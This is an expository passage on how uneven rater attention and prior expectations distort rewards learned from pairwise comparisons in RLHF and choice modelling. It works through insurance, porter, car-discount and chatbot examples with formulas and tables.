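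The larger bonus raised response times by about 40%, but in five of the six tasks the error rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with the small bonus. Error rates in those five tasks were between 40% and 90% even with $130 available. In the sixth, a set of questions with a tempting wrong answer, scores improved by about 0.2 standard deviations. Enke and colleagues could rule out gains above 3 percentage points in some tasks but only above 18 points in others, so they may have missed a moderate effect. Still, the gains were well below what 68 researchers had predicted.

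Students who didn't know how to combine the cancer rate with the test's error rates benefited little from extra time. The same could happen to a rater who studies two medical answers carefully but lacks the knowledge to tell which is right. Her long response time would suggest a high β, but she wouldn't choose the right answer as often as a high β predicts.

### What insurance choices reveal

Field data allow larger and more natural stakes, but researchers can't define a right answer for people in the field and count their mistakes. Brown and Jeon (2023), in *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice*, addressed this problem using data from Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for older people. Each person in their sample chose among about 26 plans. The website shows each plan's premium, but the out-of-pocket costs take a lot of work to calculate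 for that many plans, because they depend on the drugs the person will need and on each plan's deductible, copayments and coverage limits.

A dollar of premium and a dollar of expected out-of-pocket cost reduce a person's wealth equally, so, risk aside, someone who has worked out both should weigh them equally. If her choices respond strongly to premiums and weakly to out-of-pocket costs, the most likely explanation is that she hasn't worked out her out-of-pocket costs.

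Brown and Jeon turned this into a model based on Matějka and McKay's. They measure the stakes, s, by how much the out-of-pocket costs of the available plans vary for a given person (the standard deviation across plans). With some assumptions about her prior, the weight on out-of-pocket costs divided by the weight on premiums is

1 − 1/√(1 + 6s²/(π²λ²))

This is 0.21 when s equals λ and 0.87 when s is ten times λ. As more depends on the hidden costs, people investigate them more and the two weights converge.

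In the simplest version of the model, the weight on out-of-pocket costs is 1/λ whatever the stakes, the same constant β as for two options that look alike beforehand. The premium gets this weight plus an extra amount, because people know the premium in advance and so it also affects the default term. The extra amount shrinks as the stakes grow, so the two weights converge. The model therefore predicts that a person with more at stake will appear to care less about premiums, while her response to out-of-pocket costs stays the same.

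Brown and Jeon looked for this pattern in 206,851 choices by people who had to choose a plan because they were new to the programme or their old plan was no longer available. Their basic estimates imply that an extra $100 of premium lowers a plan's log odds by about 0.26 when the stakes are $100 and by about 0.08 when they are $1,000. The weight on out-of-pocket costs hardly changed. The premium's weight fell less when they used year-to-year changes in the same person's stakes, but the fall was still statistically significant.

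Another test used the share of people who chose the plan with the lowest total cost. If noise were uniform, this share should rise steadily with the stakes, because the cheapest plan stands out more. In Brown and Jeon's model it first falls and then rises. At low stakes, people who just pick a low premium usually do well. At moderate stakes this shortcut fails, but careful research isn't yet worthwhile. The data show such a dip. When the same people were compared across years, they were 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose the cheapest plan when their stakes were in the second-highest fifth than when they were in the lowest, and 0.9 points less likely when they were in the top fifth.

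This is good evidence against uniform noise, but weaker evidence that people investigated more. In the basic estimates, the weight on out-of-pocket costs was close to zero and had the wrong sign, as if people slightly preferred plans that would cost them more later. This weight and the weight on premiums converged only because people seemed to care less about premiums. Someone whose health worsens may also face higher stakes and want a more generous plan for reasons that Brown and Jeon's controls don't capture. Brown and Jeon acknowledge that such changes may play a role but doubt that they explain the whole pattern.

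They also estimate from their full model that the cost of information varies greatly between people, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.1. Experience with the programme lowered it. If raters vary as much, a single β would describe them poorly even if every comparison had the same stakes.

### Why people linger over close choices

Research on response times seems to suggest the opposite, since people often spend longest on choices between nearly equal options, where a mistake matters least. Experiments by Bastiaan Oud, Ian Krajbich, Ernst Fehr and co-workers found that people spent too much time on such choices even when they had an incentive to save it for choices with more at stake. Cutting them off when they took too long improved their use of time.

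This can coexist with greater attention to important choices, because a person doesn't know that two options are nearly equal until she has examined them. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence accumulating until there is enough to stop. In the simplest version, a running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the gap Δ, with random noise of unit variance. The person decides when the total reaches a in favour of either option. She picks the better option with probability σ(2aΔ), and her average decision time is (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ), which approaches a² as the gap approaches zero.

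The choice probability follows the Boltzmann model exactly, with β = 2a. Suppose she sets a before she starts, based on how important the choice looks, using 0.5 for a greeting and 1 for a question about drugs.

| Gap | Greeting: time | Accuracy | Drug question: time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 73% | 0.76 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 98% | 0.25 | over 99.9% |

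Within each subject, she spends longest on the closest pairs, and at every gap she spends longer on the drug question, so both findings are true of the same person. Spending longer on near-ties is consistent with the uniform noise assumption, since β is the same at every gap within a subject. The assumption fails because she sets a higher value of a for drugs.

The table also shows why time alone is a poor measure of care. She takes as long over two nearly equal greetings as over two drug answers with a gap of 4. If serious questions tend to have larger gaps, a researcher who pooled all the questions might find no relationship between time and importance. Response times can still help a learner estimate the gap if it also allows for differences in a.

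The finding that people spend too long on close choices is still a problem for any theory in which they manage their attention perfectly. A long deliberation suggests that the options are close, so a sensible person would settle for less evidence as time went on. People apparently do this too little. They may be better at deciding in advance how careful to be than at adjusting this while they deliberate.

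### What is known about paid raters

No published experiment appears to vary the stakes of RLHF comparisons and measure whether raters make fewer errors when the stakes are higher. The closest substitute is probably the study of Mechanical Turk workers who judged shapes, since they did short online tasks for money. But the experimenters told them what each correct answer was worth and paid them accordingly. RLHF raters usually have to judge from the text whether a comparison matters, and their pay seldom depends on what happens to users who follow the model's advice.

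The rater's own stakes may therefore differ from the user's. If she works carefully only because her employer checks a sample of her answers and treats all comparisons alike, she has as much reason to get the greeting right as the drug advice. She might then make more errors on the drug advice because it takes more effort to check. A rater who cares about the user has a reason to study the drug advice more closely. In the model, m is the payoff she gets per unit of reward. It comes from some mixture of these motives and could easily vary from one subject to another.

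Small bonuses may not change people's attention much. In Enke and colleagues' experiment, students took almost the same time to respond with no bonus as with a $1.30 bonus, and slowed down only when the bonus was a month's income. Bonuses for correct answers would also be hard to use in RLHF, because developers mostly ask for human judgments where they have no answer key.

Even if raters work harder on serious questions, β could rise or fall as the stakes increase. The students who counted balls tried harder for larger rewards, but not nearly hard enough to keep β from falling. If raters respond to a user's stakes in the same way, the learner will underestimate how much the serious comparisons matter relative to the trivial ones. It will overestimate this if raters click through the greetings almost at random and read the drug answers properly.

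## Working out the error in the size and order of learned rewards

When β varies, a learner that assumes β = 1 overestimates some reward gaps and underestimates others. To see how these errors combine, suppose that the learner has unlimited data and that the default term η is zero for every choice, so people don't lean towards either option before they look. The learner's estimates then converge to a limiting reward, which can still get the size of the gaps wrong and sometimes the order of the options.

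### Trade-offs learned from demonstrations

A learner records the choices of a hospital porter steering a delivery cart. In a corridor, the porter can steer round a bump or drive over it and jolt the load. At a blind corner, she can slow down or keep her speed and risk hitting someone. A collision is much worse than a jolt but also unlikely, so we can assume that the better choice is worth 1 more than the worse one in both places. She pays little attention in the corridor (β = 0.5) and a lot at the corner (β = 2).

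The learner infers a gap of 0.5 for the bump and 2 for the corner. It therefore treats one fast corner as four times as bad as one bump, although the two are equally bad.

A planner that uses this reward will put too much weight on avoiding corners. Suppose the cart moves to another building with two routes to the ward. One crosses three bumps, and the other has a blind corner where the cart can't slow down. The true losses are 3 and 1, but the learned losses are 1.5 and 2, so the planner takes the bumps and gives up 2 units of true reward. It would choose the corner only if the other route had more than four bumps.

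The error can also be reversed. The students who counted balls for money had a β that fell as the stakes rose. If a porter's β fell in the same way, from 2 in the corridor to 0.5 at the corner, the planner would take three blind corners at full speed to avoid one bump. A developer who knows only that β varies with the stakes, not in which direction, can't tell which mistake to expect.

Neither mistake should occur in the building where the porter gave her demonstrations, provided the learner's reward function is flexible enough to reproduce her behaviour exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that, for demonstrators who take every action at least occasionally, a Boltzmann learner finds the right optimal policies if the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is also the best one. A β that varies from state to state changes how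 often the porter makes the better choice, but she still makes it more often than the worse one. If she had ever faced a fork between three bumps and a fast corner, her choices there would have shown the learner which route was better.

But a reward function with the right optimal policy can still rank the other policies wrongly. Suppose one imperfect policy hits a bump on every trip but always slows down at the corner. Another avoids the bump but takes the corner too fast on half its trips. The true losses per trip are 1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, but the learned losses are 0.5 and 1, so the learned reward function ranks the worse policy higher. This matters whenever training stops short of the optimum, because the developer is then choosing among imperfect policies.

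For the whole ranking to be guaranteed correct, Skalse and Abate's second theorem requires the demonstrator to follow the Boltzmann model with the same β in every state, though the learner can be wrong about that β by any amount. A porter who spreads one budget of attention across the whole trip would meet this condition, because she has a single shadow cost and therefore a single β. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also notes that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in one global β. It finds no such tolerance for errors in the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

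The standard models guarantee nothing in a new environment, even if they describe the demonstrator correctly. Skalse and Abate explain that many reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but to different behaviour in another. The cart's learner can avoid this problem if its reward function is limited to bumps and fast corners. With the correct β for each place, it would have chosen the right route in the new building.

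### When β rises with the gap

Comparisons can overlap, so errors in different gaps can partly offset one another. Suppose β is proportional to the size of the gap, with β = c|Δ|. This could happen if raters could roughly tell in advance how much the options differed and took far more care over large differences. The log odds are then

ℓ = cΔ|Δ|

which is c times the square of the gap, positive when A is better and negative when B is better.

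If three items are worth 0, 1 and 3, the upper gap is twice the lower one. If raters compare only neighbouring items, the log odds are c for the lower pair and 4c for the upper pair, so the learned upper gap is four times the learned lower one.

Suppose raters also compare the item worth 3 with the item worth 0. The log odds for this pair are 9c, but those for the two smaller steps add up to only 5c. No set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly, so the learned scores can only approximate them.

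The logistic loss determines the compromise. For a single pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share. An item's score affects every pair that contains it, so at the minimum these differences sum to zero across those pairs, and the item's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins.

When choices are close to even, σ(z) is roughly 1/2 + z/4, so matching each item's wins amounts to matching its sum of log odds. If raters compare every pair equally often and the scores average zero, each item's score is the sum of its log odds divided by the number of items. The item worth 3 gets (4c + 9c)/3 = 4.33c, the item worth 1 gets (c − 4c)/3 = −c, and the item worth 0 gets (−c − 9c)/3 = −3.33c. The gap between the top two scores is 5.33c and the gap between the bottom two is 2.33c, a ratio of about 2.29.

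| Which pairs raters compare | Gap from 0 to 1 | Gap from 1 to 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbours only | c | 4c | 4 |
| All pairs, very small c | 2.33c | 5.33c | 2.29 |
| All pairs, c = 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 2.6 |
| All pairs, c = 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.38 | 3.7 |

The extra comparison brings the ratio back towards 2, but it helps less as c grows. When c is large, the top item almost always beats the bottom one, and moving their scores further apart barely changes the predicted wins. This comparison then has little influence, and the ratio approaches 4.

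So two developers could hire the same raters to judge the same items and still learn different trade-offs. The developer who mostly pairs items of similar quality would get the more distorted scale. Developers have a reason to choose such pairs, because they give the most information per label if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

### Why the order can survive

In all of these fits the three items stay in the right order. This holds for any number of items if raters compare every pair equally often and the learner can give each item its own score.

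Suppose item K is truly better than item L. When β rises with the gap, K beats any given opponent more often than L does, because its reward exceeds the opponent's by more or falls short by less. K therefore has more actual wins in total, counting each item as winning half the time against itself. The fit matches predicted wins to actual wins, so K also has more predicted wins. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that an item with more predicted wins must have a higher score, because σ always increases. So the learner ranks K above L.

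The argument works for any curve on which the chance of choosing an option keeps rising with its advantage, not only when the gap is squared. If attention depended only on the gap, and larger gaps got more attention, a developer who collected comparisons of every pair could trust the order of the learned rewards but would have reason to doubt the distances between them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the central step in a more general setting. They show that a Bradley-Terry learner ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. Their theorem holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, but it assumes that pairs are drawn uniformly at random. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives its own proof and notes that the result may fail when some pairs are compared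 more often than others.

A developer who wanted only a ranking could skip the reward model and count how many comparisons each item wins. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses this method without assuming any particular kind of noise, and finds it more robust in experiments than the alternatives tested. But counting wins ranks only items that raters have already compared, and RLHF requires scores for new responses.

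### Sparse comparisons

Raters never compare most of the possible pairs in a real dataset. The learner then has to estimate some reward gaps by adding up smaller ones, and errors in the size of the smaller gaps can make it rank options in the wrong order.

Suppose four responses are worth 2.2 (A), 2 (B), 1.1 (D) and 0 (C), and that ℓ = cΔ|Δ| as before. Raters compare B with C, A with D, and D with C, but no other pairs. The learner puts B ahead of C by 4c. It puts A ahead of D by 1.21c and D ahead of C by 1.21c, so A ends up only 2.42c ahead of C. The learner therefore ranks B well above A, although A is better.

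The scores fit every comparison perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the scores are correct when raters' attention depends on the stakes. Ranking by wins doesn't help either, because B beats its only opponent more often than A beats its only opponent. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that when some pairs are missing, a ranking by wins can differ from the Bradley-Terry ranking even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

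Splitting a gap into n equal steps divides its learned size by n, because each of the n steps has 1/n² of the full gap's log odds. With A two steps from C, the learner would rank B above A whenever B was truly worth more than about 1.56. With four steps, B would only need to be worth more than 1.1, which is half of A's true value.

Something similar can happen in RLHF, where raters compare responses to the same prompt and nobody compares a greeting with an answer about a drug. If a rater judges the stakes from the prompt alone, her β is the same for every pair of responses to that prompt. A learner that scored each prompt separately would then get the order and the ratios right within each prompt. But a reward model must generalize to new prompts, so it learns features that many prompts share.

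For example, suppose a response's true reward is its accuracy plus its warmth. The drug answers differ mainly in accuracy, and the rater's β for them is 2. The greetings differ mainly in warmth, and her β for them is 0.5. The learner gives accuracy a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 0.5. A frightened user then asks about a new diagnosis, and the model has two possible responses, one more accurate by 1 and the other warmer by 2. The true reward is higher by 1 for the warmer response, but the learned reward is higher by 1 for the more accurate one. A large neural network could learn a separate weight for warmth in medical answers only if the data included medical pairs that differed in warmth.

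### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives a formula for the limiting reward when β varies in any way at all. If all the log odds are small, the learner converges to the scores r̂ that minimize

Σ ρᵢⱼ [ℓᵢⱼ − (r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ)]²

where the sum runs over the pairs that raters compare and ρᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons between items i and j. Xing describes this as a projection. Of all the patterns of log odds that some set of scores could produce, the learner finds the one closest to the actual pattern. The error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the largest log odds.

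If β is the same for every pair, the log odds are differences between scores, so the projection leaves them unchanged. If β varies, the projection depends on ρ, so the learned reward partly reflects which comparisons the developer collected.

The same is true when the log odds are large. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to minimizing the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average again weights each pair by how often raters compare it. These weights affect the fitted scores unless some set of scores fits every pair exactly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a version of Xing's projection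 with equal weights to score language models, and recommends it as a sensible summary when the Bradley-Terry model is false. Even if it is a sensible summary of people's choices, it can still rank the options differently from the true reward.

Xing's main example has three items, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters compare each pair equally often, and ε is a small positive number.

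| Pair | True gap | β | Actual log odds | Fitted log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −0.67ε |
| A over C | 2 | 0.5ε | ε | 2.67ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 3.33ε |

In each pair, most raters choose the better item, yet the learner ranks B above A. Under the averaging rule, A's log odds add up to 2ε, while B's add up to −ε + 5ε = 4ε. B loses narrowly to A but beats C by so much that it has more wins overall.

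Xing notes that the reversal also occurs with larger log odds, such as ε = 0.4, where raters choose A over each of the others 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Counting wins shows that the learner ranks B first for every ε up to about 0.63. At that point raters choose A over each of the others 65% of the time, so the reversal is not limited to near-ties.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved that correct majorities don't guarantee a correct ranking. Their proof relies on hidden context, which is anything that affects the raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They also show that the learner ranks the options correctly if the hidden context adds independent disturbances to their values, all with the same well-behaved distribution. Uneven attention breaks this condition, because in Xing's example C's value would have to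 be hard to see when C is compared with A and easy to see when it is compared with B.

Attention in this example doesn't rise with the gap. A and C differ the most, but raters study that pair the least, and their β is ten times as high for B and C, whose gap is half the size. If β had risen with the gap, the argument from total wins would have ruled out the reversal, since raters compare every pair equally often. So the example is not evidence that people who study important choices more carefully will produce wrong rankings. The reversal requires attention to depend on something else, such as how easy a difference is to notice. B and C might be almost identical except for a glaring mistake in C, while A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either.

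With these rewards and small log odds, the learned order of A and B reverses only if the β for B and C is more than twice the sum of the other two βs. If those two are equal, raters must be more than four times as responsive to the difference between B and C as to the other differences. If A's reward is only 1.1, a β for B and C about 30% higher than the others is enough, but putting B first then loses only 0.1 in reward. Small variations in attention can therefore reorder items of nearly equal reward, but a mistake that loses a lot of reward requires large variations.

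β does vary widely, at least between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their values of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step of difference, a factor of six. If different people label different pairs, some of this variation between people becomes variation between pairs. But the task was visual, so some of the range probably reflects differences in eyesight as well as attention.

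Extra comparisons can correct the order, depending on which pairs raters compare and how often. In Xing's example with small log odds, the learner ranks A first if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The earlier example with A, B, C and D is harder to correct. A direct comparison between A and B has log odds of only 0.04c, so it does little to offset the mismatch between the two routes to C. If raters compare A with B as often as each of the other three pairs, B still leads by about 0.37c. For small c, they would have to compare A with B more than 13 times as often to put A ahead. Comparing all six pairs equally often would also put A ahead.

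Xing also looked for inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. No single set of scores fitted the votes exactly, but the misfit was only about 0.0013 bits per comparison after a rough correction for sampling noise. This is mildly reassuring about reversals like the one with three items, but we can infer little from it about the size of the learned gaps, because varying attention can distort the scale without creating any misfit.

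### What a distorted scale does to a trained policy

Doubling every learned reward would not have changed the hospital planner's route, so the rewards had to have the right trade-offs but not the right overall scale. For a chatbot, the scale matters even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

RLHF usually trains the policy to maximize its average learned reward minus a penalty. The penalty is 1/t times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is often the chatbot before this stage of training. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, developers add the penalty because the policy might otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. The exact solution, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) credits to Rafailov and colleagues, is the rule described earlier, in which ideal training at strength t multiplies the odds between two responses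 by exp(t × learned gap). If the learned gaps for some prompt are β times the true gaps, training produces the same policy for that prompt as the true reward would at strength tβ. A β of 2 therefore unintentionally halves the penalty for that prompt, and a β of 0.5 doubles it.

The effect is largest when the best response is rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the penalty as discouraging the policy from raising the probability of responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model warns a user about a drug interaction only 1% of the time, and the true reward for a response with the warning is 3 higher than for one without it. With t = 2 and correctly scaled learned rewards, the trained policy gives the warning 80% of the time. If raters' β for such questions was 0.5, the learned gap is 1.5 and the policy gives the warning only 17% of the time.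 If their β was 2, the policy gives it 99.9% of the time.

A developer might notice that the policy had moved too far from the reference model and lower t for every prompt. Suppose half the prompts are greetings and half are drug questions, and each has two responses that the reference model gives equally often, with a true reward gap of 1. With the correct scale and t = 1, the policy gives the better response 73% of the time for both kinds of prompt. With a β of 0.5 for greetings and 2 for drug questions, the developer would have to lower t to about 0.72 to keep the total KL divergence the same. The policy then gives the better greeting 59% of the time and the better drug answer 81% of the time, so the average falls only from 73% to 70%. If β instead fell as the stakes rose, the policy would give the better drug answer only 59% of the time.

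The developer could divide each prompt's learned rewards by their spread, as some training methods already do. This removes the effect of differences in β between prompts, but it also removes real differences in how much the choice of response matters. A prompt whose best response is slightly better than the rest then has as much influence on training as one whose best response prevents an injury.

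Exaggerated gaps also weaken the penalty's protection against errors in the reward model. The policy moves furthest from the reference model on the prompts with the highest β, where it may produce responses unlike any that raters saw. A weaker penalty isn't always worse, though. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that reducing the penalty during training worked notably better than keeping it fixed. Periodically updating the reference model worked better still, which the paper attributes to the penalty keeping the policy where the reward model is good.

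Compressed gaps also slow training. At the start, a simple policy gradient changes the odds between two responses at a rate proportional to the learned gap. The odds therefore change four times as fast on a prompt with a learned gap of 2 as on one with a learned gap of 0.5, even if the true gaps are equal. Pukdee and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned better from rewards with higher variance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that true reward rises quickly under certain conditions, including that the KL penalty is not too strong. Shrinking every gap has the same effect on the ideal policy as strengthening the penalty, so this condition may hold for prompts that raters studied but not for ones they skimmed.

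Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. But it fits the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy's log odds relative to the reference model in place of t times the learned gap. Varying attention therefore distorts the policy's probabilities directly.

If the learned order is also wrong, strong training can undo earlier gains. In Xing's three-item example with ε = 0.4, suppose the reference model produces each response a third of the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model exactly gives scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

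| Strength of training, t | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 15% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 1.38 |
| 10 | 23% | 77% | under 1% | 1.23 |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Training helps at first because it gets rid of C. Once t passes about 3, training mostly replaces A with B, and the true reward falls until the policy is no better than one that picks a response at random. The average learned reward rises the whole time, so the developer can't detect the fall by tracking it.

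## Working out which learned preferences are really prior expectations

A person who expects one option to be better may choose it without checking. A reward learner sees only the choice, so it may infer that she likes something about the option when she was guessing. This mistake can happen even when attention is uniform, with the same λ, and therefore the same β, for every choice, because expectations act through the default term, η.

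### An option that is probably better

Suppose a rater compares a long answer with a short one. She believes that the long answer is better by s with probability 0.6 and worse by s with probability 0.4. We can set the payoff of the short answer to 0, so the long one pays either +s or −s. Let x = s/λ, and let p stand for P0, the share of the time she picks the long answer overall. The general choice rule gives

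P(long, if it is better) = p exp(x) / (p exp(x) + 1 − p)

P(long, if it is worse) = p exp(−x) / (p exp(−x) + 1 − p)

By the result of Matějka and McKay, the right p maximizes the average logarithm of the two denominators:

0.6 log(p exp(x) + 1 − p) + 0.4 log(p exp(−x) + 1 − p)

Raising p increases the first term and reduces the second. At the maximum the two effects cancel, so

0.6 (exp(x) − 1) / [1 + p(exp(x) − 1)] = 0.4 (1 − exp(−x)) / [1 − p(1 − exp(−x))]

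Multiplying out and solving for p gives

P0 = 0.6 / (1 − exp(−s/λ)) − 0.4 / (exp(s/λ) − 1)

If this value is above 1, raising p helps all the way to 1, so P0 is 1. If it is below 0, which can happen when an option is probably worse, P0 is 0. The default term is the log odds of P0. The table shows the results for λ = 1.

| Stakes s | P0 | Default η | Picks long answer when better | Picks long answer when worse |
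|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 0.45 | 97% | 7% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.54 | 93% | 19% |
| 1 | 72% | 0.93 | 87% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 2.29 | 94% | 86% |
| 0.4 or less | 100% | infinite | 100% | 100% |

When the stakes are high, she studies both answers and her expectation matters little. As the stakes fall, checking is worth less to her and she relies more on length. When they are below about 0.96λ, she picks the long answer more often than not, even when it is worse. Below about 0.41λ, she never checks. This is reasonable by her own standards, because checking would take more effort than avoiding the mistakes is worth to her.

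The threshold of 0.41 is log(0.6/0.4), the log odds of her expectation. In general, if she expects the long answer to be better with probability q above one half, she stops looking once s/λ falls to log(q/(1 − q)), and η is never lower than this value. If she were 90% sure that the long answer was better, she would stop looking once the stakes fell to about 2.2λ.

Real people probably rely on expectations less than the theory implies. At odds of 85 to 15, the theory implies a default of at least 1.73, but the default for Dean and Neligh's students, many of whom kept looking, was only 1.18. The threshold is therefore probably a gradual change in practice, and the defaults in the table may be too large.

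### What a Boltzmann learner infers

Suppose the learner assumes the correct β of 1 but leaves out η. If it assigns a single average value to long answers at each level of stakes, that value is the log odds of P0, which is η. The true average advantage of a long answer is only 0.6s − 0.4s = 0.2s.

| Stakes s | True average advantage | Learned advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
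| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.29 |

The learned taste for length grows as the true advantage shrinks. At stakes of 0.5 it is about 23 times too large.

A learner that can also tell good long answers from bad ones still mistakenly adds η to every gap. At s = 1, a long answer that is worse by 1 appears to be worse by only 0.07. At s = 0.5, a long answer that is worse by 0.5 appears to be better by 1.79. A default can therefore reverse the order of a single pair, whereas varying attention could reverse an order only by distorting comparisons with other items.

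If the rater had no reason to expect either answer to be better, her η would be zero at any stakes, and the learner would infer the correct gap. As the stakes fell, her choices would approach 50–50 and she would look indifferent, which is nearly right because so little depends on the choice. If she expected one answer to be better, the same lack of interest would look like a strong preference.

These labels look reliable. A rater who answers from a prior expectation without looking at the options is perfectly consistent, and several raters with the same expectation would agree every time. A developer who kept only the comparisons on which raters agree would keep these labels and discard some comparisons that raters read carefully but judged differently.

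High stakes don't always prevent this problem, because P0 depends on s/λ. If a medical answer has stakes of 3 but is so hard to check that λ = 7.5, the rater would behave as she would on a trivial comparison with stakes of 0.4 and λ = 1. In both cases, she would pick the answer she expected to be better without trying to verify it.

### A list price and a hidden discount

Most options have some features that people notice at once and others that take effort to work out. In *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention*, Turlo, Fina and colleagues (2025) study a buyer deciding whether to buy a car. Its value to her is the worth of the brand, minus the list price, plus any discount. She sees the list price immediately but has to work out whether the car qualifies for the discount. A euro of discount is worth the same to her as a euro off the list price.

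A discount can take effort to evaluate even when it is stated openly. Turlo and colleagues point out that €9.90 with 16% off takes more effort to evaluate than €9.90 with €1.58 off, which in turn takes more effort than a final price of €8.32. Similarly, raters often see both answers in full but can still find it hard to work out which is better.

Turlo and colleagues simulated 1,000 inattentive buyers who made 20 choices each, with λ = 0.25. The list price and the discount varied independently over equally wide ranges. They fitted an ordinary logit model, which is the Boltzmann formula with a separate weight for each feature. Since a unit of money was worth 1 on average and 1/λ is 4, both money weights should have been about 4. The fitted weights were 4.44 for the discount and 9.16 for the list price, as if a euro of list price mattered about twice as much to buyers as a euro of discount.

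As with premiums in Brown and Jeon's insurance model, the buyer knows the list price in advance, so it affects η as well as the payoff. She learns the actual discount only after making an effort, so it can't affect η.

A logit model that forced the two money weights to be equal estimated 3.95 for money and 9.81 for the brand, much closer to the correct values of 4 and 10. But it fitted the choices far worse than the model with separate weights, so an analyst who chose between them by fit would pick the one with the wrong trade-off. The buyers were simulated to be rationally inattentive, so the experiment shows that this mistake is possible, but not how common it is among real buyers.

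The apparent weight on the discount also depends on the list price. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Turlo and colleagues consider a brand worth 2 and a discount that is equally likely to be 0 or 2, with λ = 0.5. Solving their example for several list prices gives these purchase rates:

| List price | Buys if there is no discount | Buys if there is a discount | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
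| 2.5 | 54% | 98% | 44 points |
| 3 | 12% | 88% | 76 points |
| 3.5 | 2% | 46% | 44 points |
| 3.75 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At a price of 2.25, the buyer takes the car without checking whether it comes with the discount, although it's worth the money only if it does. At 3.75 she walks away without checking, although the discount would make it a good purchase. She wants the discount just as much at every price, but finding out about it is worth her while only at prices in between. An analyst who saw only these two prices would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about discounts.

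Turlo and colleagues fitted a logit model to 5,000 simulated choices of this kind and allowed the weight on the discount to change with the price. Their estimates imply a weight of about 0.7 at a price of 2, rising to about 2.4 at a price of 3 and falling to about 1.4 at a price of 4. The correct weight is 2 at every price. An analyst could easily mistake this variation for evidence that the buyer's values aren't additive, although they are additive in the simulation.

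Price effects can seem to differ between brands for the same reason. Suppose the list price in the last example rises from 2.75 to 3.25. The log odds of buying fall by 1.80 for a brand worth 2 and by 2.18 for a brand worth 2.25. The true loss of value, which is the same for both brands, explains a fall of only 1. The rest comes from η, which changes by a different amount for each brand because the buyer starts out more inclined to buy the better one. Turlo and colleagues note that market researchers routinely give each brand its own price weight, while academics object that there is no economic reason to do so.

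A buyer can also ignore an option completely. In another simulation by Turlo and colleagues, four brands are worth 2, 1.75, 1.5 and 1, and all have the same price and chance of a discount. The buyer never chooses the fourth brand, even when it is the best purchase because only it is discounted. If the first brand is withdrawn, she starts to consider the fourth, and it becomes her most likely choice when it alone is discounted. A Boltzmann learner would infer from the first set of choices that she overwhelmingly dislikes the fourth brand, and would have to abandon that conclusion after the second set.

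### Long, confident and familiar answers

For a rater, length is like the list price, which is easy to see, and accuracy is like the discount, which takes effort to work out. Xing notes that raters tend to rely on surface qualities such as length, layout, fluency and confident tone, because these are easy to judge, and may overlook flaws that only careful thought would reveal. Each surface quality can then affect the rating both through its value to the user and as a hint about the rest of the answer. If length has no value in itself, all of its learned weight comes from raters using it as a hint.

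The same reasoning suggests that accuracy will appear to matter most when two answers look equally good. If one is long, confident and neatly laid out while the other is short and hesitant, the rater may choose without checking the facts. A learner trained on many such pairs would underestimate how much the rater cares about accuracy, just as the analyst who saw only extreme prices underestimated the value of the discount.

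These errors may not show up in the fit. Xing considers a default equal to b(A) − b(B), where b measures how appealing each answer looks before the rater studies it. The Bradley-Terry model then fits the choices exactly, with a learned reward of βr + b. The learner ranks the worse answer first whenever its advantage in b exceeds β times its disadvantage in true reward. If confidence adds 0.93 to b and β is 1, a confident answer whose true reward is 0.5 lower gets a learned reward that is 0.43 higher. The comparisons are all consistent with one another, so checking them for contradictions wouldn't reveal the problem.

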